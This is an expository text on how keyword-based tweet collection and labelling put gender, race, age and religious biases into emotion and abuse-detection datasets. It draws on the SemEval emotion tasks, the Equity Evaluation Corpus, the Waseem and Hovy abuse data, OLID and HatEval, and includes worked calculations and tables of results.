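For the 2017 round, Mohammad and Kiritchenko (2018), in *Understanding Emotions*, added emojis, emoticons and words close to the emotion words in an embedding space. They retrieved more than 60 million tweets in June and July. They then applied the same limits, selected 1,400 tweets for each emotion and removed the final query term from 100 of them. These tweets became the development and test sets.

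### What a program can learn from such data

Apart from the edited copies, every tweet in the anger training set contains an anger term. A program trained on it learns which words accompany stronger anger among tweets retrieved by a search for anger terms, rather than which words distinguish angry tweets from ordinary ones.

An invented example shows how a demographic word could still acquire a bias. Suppose "brother" and "sister" each occur in 20 anger tweets. For "brother", 12 tweets were collected with strong terms such as "furious" and average a score of 0.7, while eight were collected with mild terms such as "annoyed" and average 0.4. For "sister", eight were collected with strong terms and 12 with mild ones, with the same averages for each group. The average score is 0.58 for tweets with "brother" and 0.52 for tweets with "sister". A program that uses only single words could give "brother"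 the higher weight, even if the annotators scored every tweet correctly.

The valence data are closer to the abuse datasets discussed earlier. Their training portion came from 600 joy tweets and 200 tweets each for anger, fear and sadness. A word's weight for valence therefore depends partly on whether joy terms or negative terms retrieved the tweets that contain it, similar to the selection ratio for abusive and harmless posts.

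### How annotators scored the tweets

People find it hard to rate emotion on a fine numerical scale. One annotator may give a tweet 79 out of 100 where another gives 62, and the same person may score it differently on different days. The organisers instead used best-worst scaling, in which an annotator reads four tweets and picks the writers who seem to feel an emotion most and least strongly. If the annotator picks A as most angry and D as least, those two choices settle five of the six comparisons between pairs of tweets, leaving only B against C.

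For EmoInt, each tweet appeared in eight different sets of four, and three people judged each set, which gave 24 judgments per tweet. The score is the share of judgments that picked the tweet as "most" minus the share that picked it as "least", rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, a tweet with 12 "most" choices and three "least" choices has a raw score of (12 − 3)/24 = 0.375, which rescales to (0.375 + 1)/2, or about 0.69.

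To check reliability, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez repeatedly split the judgments into two random halves and computed a score for each tweet from each half. The average correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.80 for anger to 0.88 for joy, so the scores are much more than noise. The labels could still be biased, because annotators who shared a stereotype would also agree with one another.

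### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The 8,640 test sentences described earlier make up the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Kiritchenko and Mohammad filled the gap in each template with one of 60 terms for a person, either one of 20 noun phrases or one of 40 first names. The noun phrases form ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", "this girl" and "this boy", and "my aunt" and "my uncle". Each combination of race and gender has ten names, including Ebony and Latisha, Darnell and Malik, Betsy and Heather, and Adam and Roger. Seven templates also take one of 20 emotion words and the other four don't, so the total is 60 × 20 × 7 + 60 × 4 = 8,640.

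The emotion words came from the same four thesaurus categories as the query terms, so most test sentences contain the kind of word used to collect the training tweets. The four templates without an emotion word, such as "I talked to my mom yesterday", have few close matches in the training set, where even the edited copies originally contained an emotion term.

The test sentences also describe other people's emotions, as in "My daughter feels devastated", whereas annotators had scored the tweets for the writer's own feelings. The test sentences have no reference scores, because only the difference within each pair matters.

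Teams had to run their programs on these sentences, whose purpose the organisers revealed only after the competition. For each submission, Kiritchenko and Mohammad took the difference in score for every matched pair and used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was distinguishable from zero. They ran 438 tests, two for each of 219 submissions, so they lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05/438, or about 0.0001. Without that correction, about 22 of 438 unbiased results would have appeared significant by chance.

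Researchers still use the corpus. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists it among the benchmarks for sentiment analysis, and *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) tests current models with a similar swap, changing only the gender in image captions.

### Which way the submissions leaned

Most submissions gave one group consistently higher scores than the other. The difference was significant for gender in 167 of the 219 submissions (76%) and for race in 186 (85%). The table shows how many submissions gave the higher scores to each group.

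| Task | Female | Male | No significant gender difference | African American | European American | No significant race difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most submissions scored sentences with African American names higher on anger, fear and sadness, and sentences with European American names higher on joy and valence. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect this to a stereotype that associates African Americans with negative emotions. The pattern for gender varied more by emotion, and the submissions were almost evenly split on sadness.

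The differences were mostly small. Among submissions with a significant bias, the average differences were no more than 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, though the largest difference for a single pair of sentences was 0.34.

A submission could score individual sentences unfairly even if it showed no significant gender difference overall. On anger, the 12 submissions with no significant difference had an average gap of about 0.04 in each direction, at least twice the average gaps in the submissions that consistently favoured one gender. Their errors cancelled out across the test, but a person whose sentence was affected would still have received the wrong score. Most of these 12 submissions also did poorly on the ordinary test tweets.

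### How the baseline responds to a swap

These programs drew on many sources besides the training tweets, so the table cannot show where their biases came from. The baseline is more informative because it was a support vector machine that used only unigrams from the training data. It was less accurate than most entries. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with the annotators' across the four emotions, compared with 0.65 for the median team and 0.80 for the winner.

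The organisers do not state whether the 2018 baseline was linear, but Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez describe their 2017 benchmark as a linear support vector machine that used the presence or absence of words and phrases as features. If the 2018 baseline was also linear, it worked like the bag-of-words model described earlier. Replacing "brother" with "sister" would then change the score by the weight of "sister" minus the weight of "brother", whatever the template or emotion word.

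For names, the same rule applies to the averages of the two lists:

race difference = average weight of the 20 African American names − average weight of the 20 European American names

A name that never appears in the training tweets has no weight, so it adds nothing to the score. Suppose three of the 20 names on one list appear in the training data, each with a weight of 0.04, and no name on the other list does. The race difference is then 3 × 0.04/20 = 0.006. Three of the 40 names would have produced all of it, perhaps because of a few tweets each. With only about 1,500 to 2,250 tweets for each emotion, some names on the lists, such as Torrance or Nichelle, may well have been absent.

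### What the baseline's score spreads measure

Kiritchenko and Mohammad report the spread of the baseline's differences, which is the largest difference between paired sentences minus the smallest. The spread was between 0.09 and 0.2 for gender and below 0.002 for race. They describe both biases as small.

If the gender spread, the gap between the largest and smallest differences, is 0.2, at least one of those differences must be 0.1 or more from zero. So at least one swap of a female phrase for a male one changed the baseline's score by at least 0.045 on the task with the narrowest spread, and by at least 0.1 on the task with the widest.

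The race spread does not measure the size of the race bias. Each combination of template and emotion word has only one race comparison, always between the same two lists of names. In a linear unigram model, all 144 comparisons therefore have the same difference, so the spread (the largest difference minus the smallest) is zero whether African American names raise the score by 0.001 or by 0.3. The reported spread of less than 0.002 is consistent with a linear model whose scores had been rounded, and is not evidence that the baseline treated the two lists almost alike.

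The unigram baseline tended to give sentences with male phrases higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences with female phrases higher scores for valence. Kiritchenko and Mohammad do not report a gender tendency for joy. For race, the baseline gave sentences with European American names higher scores on all four emotions, including joy, and sentences with African American names higher scores for valence. The organisers trained a separate model for each task on a different set of tweets, so a few names in a few tweets could push two models in opposite directions. That could explain why the race results for joy and valence differ, when the two would be expected to go together.

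### Whether the collected data carry the bias

Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that the training data contain "some biases", because words associated with a gender or race tend to appear in tweets with certain emotion scores. They add that data collected by distant supervision, a term they use broadly, can be a source of bias. The first conclusion is well supported for gender. The baseline learned about "my uncle" and "this woman" only from the training tweets, so the differences in its weights must reflect those tweets.

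Those tweets may not reflect a stable pattern. An ordinary word for a relative may occur in only a handful of the roughly 1,700 anger tweets, so a few unusually angry ones could determine its weight. The t-test does not address this, because it treats the test sentences as the sample. In a linear unigram model, each of the ten noun pairs produces practically the same difference in all 144 of its sentences, as does the comparison of names. The 1,584 gender comparisons therefore amount to 11 separate measurements, each repeated 144 times. This repetition makes the t statistic more than 12 times as large, so an average only about 0.3 standard errors from zero across the 11 measurements would pass even the corrected threshold. A better test would be to retrain the baseline on many resampled sets of tweets and check how often each difference kept the same direction.

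In *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022) trained a similar support vector machine on the same English competition data, with words weighted by how distinctive they are, and scored the same kind of test sentences. They found no significant effect of gender or race on any of the four emotions. However, their regression did not match each sentence with its counterpart, so the large difference between "ecstatic" and "miserable" counted as noise and made a small effect of "sister" or "brother" harder to detect. Their result is a reason to doubt that the English baseline had a strong average bias, but it does not contradict the size of the score changes from individual word swaps.

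The same method did find gender effects in other languages. The Arabic model gave sentences about women significantly lower scores on all four emotions, and the Spanish model gave them higher scores for anger. Adjectives in both languages have masculine and feminine forms, so replacing a man with a woman can change several words in the sentence. In a unigram model, each changed word shifts the score by the difference between the two forms' weights. The Spanish query list deliberately included both forms of nouns and adjectives, so the search terms could indicate gender.

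The experiment shows that a keyword-collected dataset can pass on a bias, but even a stable association would not show that the keywords created it. People may write more angrily about men in all kinds of tweets, in which case a classifier trained on a random sample would learn the same association. The annotators may also have read the same words as angrier when the tweet was about a man. Kiritchenko and Mohammad do not name individual unigrams, so readers cannot trace a unigram's weight back to the query terms that collected the tweets containing it. They also had no randomly sampled training set for comparison.

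Wegge and Klinger (2023) offer some evidence in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* that emotion data can acquire odd associations even when it isn't collected by search. They sorted the texts in several emotion datasets by topic, trained classifiers with one topic left out, and compared performance on that topic and the others. The gap was largest in a dataset of personal stories, which researchers had collected by asking people to describe an event that made them feel a given emotion. The F1 score was 68 on familiar topics and 59 on the missing one. People asked about sadness often wrote about death, so a classifier could learn the topic instead of the feeling.

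The same gap was only one point both in a set of tweets collected by hashtag and in a set of sentences from uniformly sampled fairy tales. Because the hashtags named subjects of debate, such as feminism and abortion, this comparison is weak evidence about searches for emotion words. It does show that texts chosen without keywords can still contain such associations.

### Why most submissions leaned the other way on race

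The baseline and most submissions agreed on the direction of the race difference for joy, but disagreed for anger, fear, sadness and valence. If the training tweets had been the main source of the submissions' race bias, most submissions should have leaned the same way as the baseline. The disagreement fits Kiritchenko and Mohammad's remark that other learning methods and language resources can "accentuate, reverse, or mask" a bias in the training data.

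Bias about names likely enters through word embeddings. A unigram model learns nothing about the name Lakisha if no training tweet contains it, but an embedding built from millions of other texts still has a position for the name. If that position is close to words for anger, a program that uses the embedding may give text containing the name a higher anger score.

Câmara and colleagues' results illustrate how much the added resource matters. They represented the same English training tweets with different pretrained language models. Sentences about women scored significantly lower on anger than sentences about men with an English model, but significantly higher with a multilingual one.

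Keyword collection may still have contributed to the submissions' biases, because some of the added resources also came from searches. The winning team used features from the emoji-prediction model by Felbo and colleagues, which was trained on tweets selected for containing common emojis. Several teams used a collection, supplied by the organisers, of about 100 million tweets containing emotion query words. Mohammad and colleagues report which resources were popular, but not how each one affected the bias. A program could therefore have picked up its race bias from one keyword-collected dataset while the official training set biased it in the opposite direction.

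### Age terms in emoticon-labelled tweets

*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018) comes closer to tracing an association to particular training examples. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues tested 15 popular sentiment tools on sentences written by real people. They gathered 4,151 posts and 64,283 comments from a community of older bloggers and selected 121 sentences that used "old", "older" or "oldest" about people or ageing. They then made a second version of each with "young", "younger" or "youngest".

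Díaz and colleagues' headline result is that sentences with "young" were 66% more likely to be scored positive than neutral. Their regression allowed the effect of age to differ between types of tool, and this ratio of 1.66 applies only to the reference group, which is tools that add up scores from a word list and whose makers had checked them on text other than social media. For tools trained on labelled text, the regression multiplies the ratio by 0.59, which gives about 0.98, or practically no difference. When the researchers analysed the 15 tools one by one, four were significantly more likely to score the "young" version positive, and three of those four relied on word lists, so this part of the study is mainly evidence about word lists.

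To study training data, Díaz and colleagues built their own classifiers from the dataset behind Sentiment140, one of the 15 tools. Its creators had labelled more than a million tweets positive or negative by their emoticons. This is distant supervision in the strict sense, so no annotator could have misjudged a tweet about an old person. Díaz and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a bag of words three times, once on all the tweets, once on only the 13,781 tweets that their filter for "old" and "young" picked out, and once on the rest. They tested each version on 169 pairs of blog sentences.

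| Training tweets | Average probability of positive, "young" | Average probability of positive, "old" | Difference | Extra "young" sentences classed as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 0.067 | 13.6% |
| Only those with age terms | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.067 | 24.3% |
| All except those with age terms | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.006 | 1.2% |

The difference was significant for the first two classifiers but not for the third. The first two had the same average difference, but the second changed 41 of the 169 final labels, compared with 23 for the first. The second classifier's average probabilities lay on either side of 0.5, where the label switches from negative to positive, so the same shift moved more sentences across that threshold.

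Díaz and colleagues conclude that the bias came from the labels of the tweets with age terms. They had also considered that removing those tweets might make the bias worse by leaving the classifier with too few examples about age. This was hardly possible in a bag-of-words model, because if no training tweet contains "old" or "young", neither word has a weight, and replacing one with the other cannot change the score. The experiment thus confirms what the formula for a linear model predicts. The small remaining difference may have come from related forms such as "older" and "younger", if the filter missed some. In a shorter 2019 version of *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, the researchers warn that removing tweets may not work for classifiers that take word order into account.

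The first two classifiers, which used only emoticons as labels, learned to treat "old" as a more negative word than "young". To check whether this came from people complaining about things like old phones and old cars, Díaz and colleagues used a narrower set of 1,550 tweets containing phrases about people, such as "young man" and "older people", and obtained similar results.

As in the earlier #sad and #happy example, the labels cannot show whether writers feel worse when they tweet about old people or only add a sad emoticon more readily.

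## Words for women, religions and ethnic groups in abuse data

The organisers of the emotion competition searched for words about feelings, and words such as "sister" entered the data because the retrieved tweets happened to contain them. People who build abuse datasets often search for terms that name women, religions or ethnic groups, or for disputes in which people attack these groups. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) published their query terms along with their data, 16,914 tweets labelled sexist, racist or neither. Wiegand and colleagues reported that by 2019 researchers on abuse detection used this dataset far more than any other, and they examined how the search had affected ordinary words.

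### The 17 query terms

Waseem and Hovy first searched by hand for common slurs and other terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. They noted which terms kept appearing in hateful tweets and which users posted many such tweets. They used the resulting list of 17 terms to retrieve 136,052 tweets over two months, and labelled about an eighth of these.

Seven of the terms concern women and feminism: "MKR", "feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism", "notallmen", "blameonenotall", "gamergate" and "sjw" (short for "social justice warrior"). "MKR" is the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest whose viewers often sent sexist tweets to the female contestants. Six terms concern religion, ethnicity or migration: "islam terrorism", "arab terror", "asian drive", "immigrant", "jsil" (a name for Israel modelled on "ISIL") and the n-word. The other four are spellings of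 "victim card" and "race card", which people use to accuse others of exploiting their minority status.

Some of these search terms pair a group with an accusation. A search for "islam terrorism" normally returns only tweets with both words, so a tweet about a Ramadan dinner would have to enter the dataset some other way. Waseem and Hovy argue that their method does collect harmless uses of such words, citing a tweet that argues that banning Muslims from entering a country solves nothing. But that tweet belongs to the same dispute as the hateful ones, so it does not help a classifier recognise as harmless the many tweets that mention Muslims in connection with food, family or work.

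Waseem and Hovy trained a logistic regression on strings of one to four characters and listed the 20 strings that counted most towards each class. The list for racism includes "isla", "slam", "musl" and "slim", which are pieces of "Islam" and "Muslim". The list for sexism includes "wom", "girl", "fem" and pieces of "bitch".

Two of the five strings that the classifier weighted most heavily as signs of sexism were "ka" and "kat". Kat was a contestant on *My Kitchen Rules*, and her name made up 0.57% of the words in the sexist tweets, more than "girls" at 0.48%. A woman's first name became one of the classifier's strongest signs of sexism because the researchers had searched for the programme she appeared on.

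The labels probably strengthened this association. An outside annotator reviewed them, and 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism. Almost all of the annotator's changes replaced "sexist" or "racist" with "neither". For example, Waseem and Hovy had labelled the tweet "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" sexist, and the annotator disagreed. Waseem and Hovy preferred the label "sexist" for many tweets that lacked context. If they applied it to complaints about a contestant's cooking, they would have linked the programme's hashtag and the contestants' names to sexism in a way that the search alone would not have.

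### Three accounts

Waseem and Hovy reported that 613 users posted the 3,383 sexist tweets and nine posted the 1,972 racist ones. In the copy of the data that Wiegand and colleagues used, two accounts, "Yes You're Sexist" and "Male Tears #4648", had posted 1,320 and 948 sexist tweets, more than 70% of the total. A single account, "Vile Islam", had posted 1,915 of the racist tweets, or 99%.

A classifier trained on these tweets may therefore learn how one person writes about Islam. One possible sign of this is that the strings weighted most heavily for racism include single letters such as "l", "a" and "e". Nearly every tweet contains those letters, so they can separate the classes only by how often they occur, which depends largely on tweet length. Racist tweets averaged 60 characters and tweets in neither class averaged 48, so the classifier may partly have learned that one account wrote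 long tweets.

Two other teams added information about the author to their classifiers and reported good results, but they tested only on this dataset. Wiegand and colleagues expect the benefit to be smaller on other datasets, since racist tweets normally come from far more than one account. They recommend limiting the number of posts per author, as the organisers of the emotion competition did.

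The accounts may also explain the dataset's best-known oddity, which is that many of its sexist tweets say women should not be football commentators even though none of the 17 query terms mentions football. "Not", "sexist" and "call" are among the ten most frequent words in the sexist tweets, which suggests openings such as "I'm not sexist, but" and "call me sexist, but". An account named "Yes You're Sexist" could plausibly have collected and reposted remarks with those openings. If so, its owner was also searching by keyword, and the researchers' dataset includes the results.

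### How a topic word stands in for a group

In Waseem and Hovy's data, none of the ten words with the highest PMI with abuse names a group. In order, they are "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Several fit familiar jokes about female drivers, comedians and sports commentators. "Driver" could also come from the query "asian drive", and "pedophile" and "outlaw" from the account that attacked Islam.

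Swear words and insults fill the top ranks in Founta and colleagues' data, but those ranks also partly reflect a query, because lists of offensive words helped to select the dataset's boosted tweets. The comparison therefore makes the dataset look slightly better than it is. Still, a classifier that associates "idiot" with abuse will be right much more often than one that associates "football" with it.

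A topic word can carry a bias against a group. Suppose that "women" occurs in 300 abusive tweets and 300 harmless ones, and that "football" occurs in 100 of those abusive tweets but in no harmless tweets. A logistic regression can account for these 100 tweets by giving "football" a large weight. The remaining tweets with "women" are 200 abusive and 300 harmless, so "women" itself may get little or no weight. The classifier would then flag "Women's football final tonight", mostly because of "football".

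A template test that replaced "women" with "men" in that sentence would miss this, because the score would barely change and the classifier would seem to treat the two alike. Its false positives would still fall on people who write about football, including the women who play it. Swapping identity terms measures only the part of the association that the classifier attaches to the terms themselves.

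Wiegand and colleagues' football test, described earlier, does measure how often a classifier flags harmless tweets. Their classifier flagged 350 of the 500 new tweets, although at most 25 of the 500 were abusive. It therefore flagged at least 325 harmless tweets, a false positive rate of at least 68%.

When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words and retrained the classifier, its F1 fell by almost six points, although those words made up only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The 25 words came from the 100 with the highest PMI, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary, and they note that the data contain more such words. The topics' full contribution to F1 is therefore probably larger than six points.

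In other datasets, names of companies or people stand in for a group. "CBS" and "Hollywood" were two of the most predictive words in Warner and Hirschberg's data, where abusive posts repeat the prejudice that Jews control the American media. A classifier trained on those posts could flag a comment about a television show. The Arabic names in Kumar and colleagues' Facebook data stand in for a group more directly than a topic does, because a name also appears in posts that its owner signs, receives or is mentioned in.

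The table lists the measurements for individual words. For Waseem and Hovy's data, it combines their figures with the PMI ranks from Wiegand and colleagues.

| Word | Dataset | How the builders found posts | Measured association |
|---|---|---|---|
| "commentator" | Waseem and Hovy | Query terms and prolific users | Highest PMI with abuse |
| "football" | Waseem and Hovy | Query terms and prolific users | Third-highest PMI with abuse |
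| "driver" | Waseem and Hovy | Query terms and prolific users | Tenth-highest PMI with abuse |
| "women" | Waseem and Hovy | Query terms and prolific users | 0.83% of words in sexist tweets; "wom" among the 20 heaviest strings |
| "Kat" | Waseem and Hovy | Query terms and prolific users | 0.57% of words in sexist tweets; "kat" the fifth-heaviest string |
| "Islam" | Waseem and Hovy | Query terms and prolific users | 1.44% of words in racist tweets; "isla" the fourth-heaviest string |
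| "Muslims" | Waseem and Hovy | Query terms and prolific users | 1.01% of words in racist tweets; "musl" among the 20 heaviest strings |
| "Jews" | Waseem and Hovy | Query terms and prolific users | 0.37% of words in racist tweets |
| "Jew" | Warner and Hirschberg | Sampling aimed at abuse, several sources | Almost 80% of 256 mentions in abusive posts |
| "Hollywood" | Warner and Hirschberg | Sampling aimed at abuse, several sources | Among the most predictive words |
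| "Nahid" | Kumar and colleagues | Facebook pages on topics that attract abuse | Strong correlation with abuse, no figure given |
| "bitch" | Founta and colleagues | Mostly random sample with a boosted part | Highest PMI with abuse |

Word frequency is weaker evidence than the other measures, because a word can be common in racist tweets simply by being common everywhere. For example, "not" is the most common word in the sexist tweets and the fourth most common in the racist ones. The strings with heavy weights in the classifier are better evidence because they help separate one class from the others. The figure for "Jew" is the clearest evidence. Only 14.3% of all posts in that dataset are abusive, so the odds of abuse are more than 20 times as high for a mention of "Jew" as for a post in general.

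### What happens on other datasets

Wiegand and colleagues became suspicious of Waseem and Hovy's data because classifiers did so well on it. They first measured how many of the abusive posts in each of six datasets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. Abuse without such words is usually harder to detect, and classifiers generally scored lower on datasets that had more of it. But a standard classifier reached an F1 of 80.5 on Waseem and Hovy's data, even though fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained an abusive word.

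They then tested each classifier on the other five datasets. Each score is a macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 for abusive posts and the F1 for harmless posts.

| Training data | Collection | Abusive posts with an abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Boosted random sampling | 76.9% | 88.2 | 60.3 to 85.8 |
| Founta and colleagues | Boosted random sampling | 75.9% | 87.3 | 61.3 to 84.7 |
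| Razavi and colleagues | Boosted random sampling | 64.7% | 83.3 | 60.2 to 73.3 |
| Warner and Hirschberg | Aimed at abuse | 51.3% | 71.8 | 49.3 to 61.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Aimed at abuse | 44.4% | 80.5 | 53.0 to 61.7 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Aimed at abuse | 32.7% | 70.4 | 55.7 to 69.3 |

The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data lost between 18.8 and 27.5 points, depending on the dataset. It scored 60.9 on Founta and colleagues' tweets, where labeling every tweet harmless would have scored about 46. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on the same tweets, close to the 87.3 of a classifier trained on them.

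Wiegand and colleagues conclude that bias in the data caused the high score on Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The football test supports this, but the drop in score on other datasets also has other causes. Waseem and Hovy labelled only sexism and racism, so a classifier that had learned their definition perfectly would not flag an insult unrelated to gender or ethnicity, and would score lower on a dataset of general abuse. Also, not every dataset aimed at abuse produced a classifier that did much worse on other data. The one trained on Kumar and colleagues' Facebook posts scored 69.3 on Wikipedia comments, only about a point below its score on its own data.

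### A template test for words about women and men

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, noticed that a model trained on an existing dataset classed "You are a good woman" as sexist. Scores on existing datasets cannot show how a classifier treats "woman" and "man" in the same sentence, so they tested this with templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" and "Being (identity term) is (adjective)". They filled the templates with matched pairs such as "woman" and "man", using both offensive adjectives and verbs, such as "disgusting", and harmless ones, such as "nice". This produced 576 pairs of sentences, balanced between abusive and harmless.

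Park and colleagues trained models on two datasets. The first combined Waseem and Hovy's collection with a follow-up by Waseem, leaving out the racist tweets. It had about 18,000 tweets, 33% of them sexist. The second, from Founta and colleagues, had about 60,000 tweets, 18.5% of them abusive or hateful. On each dataset they trained three kinds of neural network: a convolutional network, which detects short informative phrases; a recurrent network, which processes the words in order; and a recurrent network with attention, which learns to give some words more weight. Each network started with either random numbers for each word or one of two sets of pretrained word embeddings. They ran every combination ten times and averaged the results.

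Their main measure was the FPED. With only two groups and equally many harmless sentences for each, the overall false positive rate lies halfway between the rates for female and male terms. The two gaps then add up to the full distance between the groups:

FPED = | FPR_female − FPR_male |

An FPED of 0.365 therefore means that the false positive rates for the two genders were 36.5 percentage points apart.

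| Network | Starting embeddings | FPED, sexism data | FPED, Founta and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Random | 0.249 | 0.045 |
| Convolutional | FastText | 0.327 | 0.001 |
| Convolutional | word2vec | 0.263 | 0.021 |
| Recurrent | Random | 0.136 | 0.010 |
| Recurrent | FastText | 0.284 | 0.018 |
| Recurrent | word2vec | 0.254 | 0.037 |
| Recurrent with attention | Random | 0.219 | 0.039 |
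| Recurrent with attention | FastText | 0.365 | 0.005 |
| Recurrent with attention | word2vec | 0.306 | 0.026 |

The smallest gap on the sexism data was three times the largest gap on Founta and colleagues' data, and every experiment showed bias against female terms. Park and colleagues attribute this to the many sexist tweets that mention women and the shortage of harmless tweets that mention them.

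Pretrained embeddings widened the gap in all six comparisons on the sexism data but narrowed it in four of six on Founta and colleagues' data. The embeddings more likely spread an association already in the tweets than introduced the bias themselves, since bias from the embeddings should have appeared after training on either dataset. Because "woman", "wife" and "lady" lie close together in the embedding space, a network that learns to associate one of them with sexism also raises its scores for the others.

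The two datasets differ in more than how the tweets were collected. Founta and colleagues' dataset is more than three times as large and has a smaller share of positive examples. Crowdworkers labelled it, while Waseem and Hovy did much of their own labelling. The datasets also cover different kinds of abuse. Sexism is usually about women, so "woman" would be more common in sexist tweets than in others even in a random sample with perfect labels. General abuse has no such connection to women. Park and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to size, class balance and systematic collection, but don't separate their effects.

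The test also suits Founta and colleagues' data better than the sexism data. It counts "You are a disgusting man" as abusive, but a model trained to find sexism wouldn't be expected to flag that sentence. Park and colleagues report each model's AUC on the template sentences. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random abusive sentence above a random harmless one. For models trained on the sexism data it was only 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With pretrained embeddings, the models trained on Founta and colleagues' data had an AUC of at least 0.995. A model that makes so few errors can't have a large FPED. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences overall, its FPED is at most 0.04, even if every error is on a sentence with a female term.

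The fairest comparison is therefore between the networks that started with random numbers. Trained on the data of Founta and colleagues, these had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.91, so they made enough errors for a large gap to appear, but their FPED was only 0.010 to 0.045. On the sexism data, the same networks had an FPED of 0.136 to 0.249. The difference between the two datasets is real, but the experiment does not show how much of it comes from the search. Park and colleagues then tested several corrections, including swapping male and female words in the training data.

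### "She is" and "he is" as query terms

Some dataset builders deliberately include gendered phrases in their search terms. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which has 14,100 tweets. Its search terms include "she is", "he is" and "you are", which often begin insults but are not insulting themselves. Researchers still train models on OLID, as in *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025).

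Zampieri and colleagues first tried nine terms on 300 tweets and dropped those that retrieved little offensive content, such as "they are", for which 5.9% of tweets were offensive. They kept "he is" despite its low rate of 15%, "in order to avoid gender bias". In the full dataset, 32.4% of the tweets found with "he is" were offensive, compared with 26.6% for "she is" and 21.0% for "you are". The trial had only about 33 tweets per term, so 15% was roughly five tweets, and the rise to 32.4% may be due to chance.

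The difference between "he is" and "she is" in the full data is harder to attribute to chance. Half of OLID comes from six political terms and half from four others, including these two phrases. Each term within a half has the same number of tweets, so each phrase has about 1,760. With that many tweets, the gap of 5.8 percentage points is nearly four times its standard error.

A search that treated the genders alike produced a dataset in which tweets about a man were somewhat more often offensive. Across OLID, 32.9% of tweets are offensive, so "she is" is a mild sign of a harmless tweet and "he is" is close to neutral. This reverses the pattern in the sexism data. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which a query that names a group and has no other condition has a selection ratio of 1. OLID also counts any profanity as offensive, which affects the result.

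The decision to keep "he is" after the trial depended on five tweets. If Zampieri and colleagues had dropped it, they would have lost most of the roughly 1,190 harmless tweets it supplied. Tweets about men would then have come mainly from the political terms and from a search for tweets that Twitter had flagged as unsafe, 58.9% of which were offensive. This could have either strengthened or weakened the link between "he" and offensive language.

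The political terms also name groups. Of the tweets found with "liberals", 38.0% were offensive, compared with 23.2% of those found with "conservatives". Each word retrieved about 1,175 tweets. A unigram model trained on OLID could easily score "liberals" as more offensive than "conservatives", though Zampieri and colleagues did not run a template test on their models.

### The hate speech and misogyny competitions

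HatEval, a 2019 competition on hate speech against immigrants and women, drew its tweets partly from searches for neutral words, insults and polarised hashtags (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 5*). The most common of these terms in the English tweets are "migrant", "refugee", "#buildthatwall", "bitch", "hoe" and "women". The organisers also followed the accounts of likely victims and downloaded the past tweets of people they had identified as haters.

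The neutral terms should bring in ordinary tweets about each group, while the insults and hashtags bring in hostile ones. How often tweets containing "women" or "migrant" are labeled abusive depends on how many tweets come from each kind of term. A tweet found with "#buildthatwall" is likely to mention migrants and oppose them, but a tweet found with "hoe" may be about anyone.

About 10% of the annotated tweets were hateful, and the organisers raised this share to about 42% by over-representing hateful tweets. If they picked tweets at random within each class, this multiplied the odds that a tweet containing any given word was hateful by about 6.5. For example, if 20% of the tweets containing one word were hateful, that share would rise to about 62%, while a share of 5% for another word would rise to about 25%. The odds ratio between the two words stays the same, but a classifier that needs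 a probability above one half would now flag tweets based on the first word alone.

As this would suggest, most of the errors shared by the competition's best systems were false positives. Basile and colleagues found that all three of the best English systems misclassified the same 569 test tweets, and 507 of these (89.1%) were harmless tweets labelled hateful. Those 507 were 29% of the roughly 1,740 harmless tweets in the test set, whereas the hateful tweets that all three missed were only 5% of the hateful total. In one false positive, the writer fondly quotes her mother, who had jokingly called herself a "Bitch" while showing off new shoes. In Spanish, 76% of the shared errors were false positives, including a pun by someone who calls himself a "sudaca", a slur for South Americans. Both words were among the most frequent query terms.

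Two examples do not show that query terms caused most of the errors, and Basile and colleagues give no count. The raised share of hate cannot explain the errors alone either, because it was nearly the same in the test set as in the training set. A difference in how the two sets were collected may have contributed, as most of the training tweets about women came from earlier competitions, while the organisers collected the test tweets between July and September 2018.

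Those earlier competitions were on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI). According to *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)*, the English query terms included three gendered insults. The organisers also monitored the accounts of possible victims, such as well-known feminists and women attacked during the "gamergate" dispute, and downloaded the past tweets of men and women who said on their profiles that they hated women. They then selected tweets containing several keywords. This favours tweets with two insults, or an insult and another keyword, over tweets with only one keyword.

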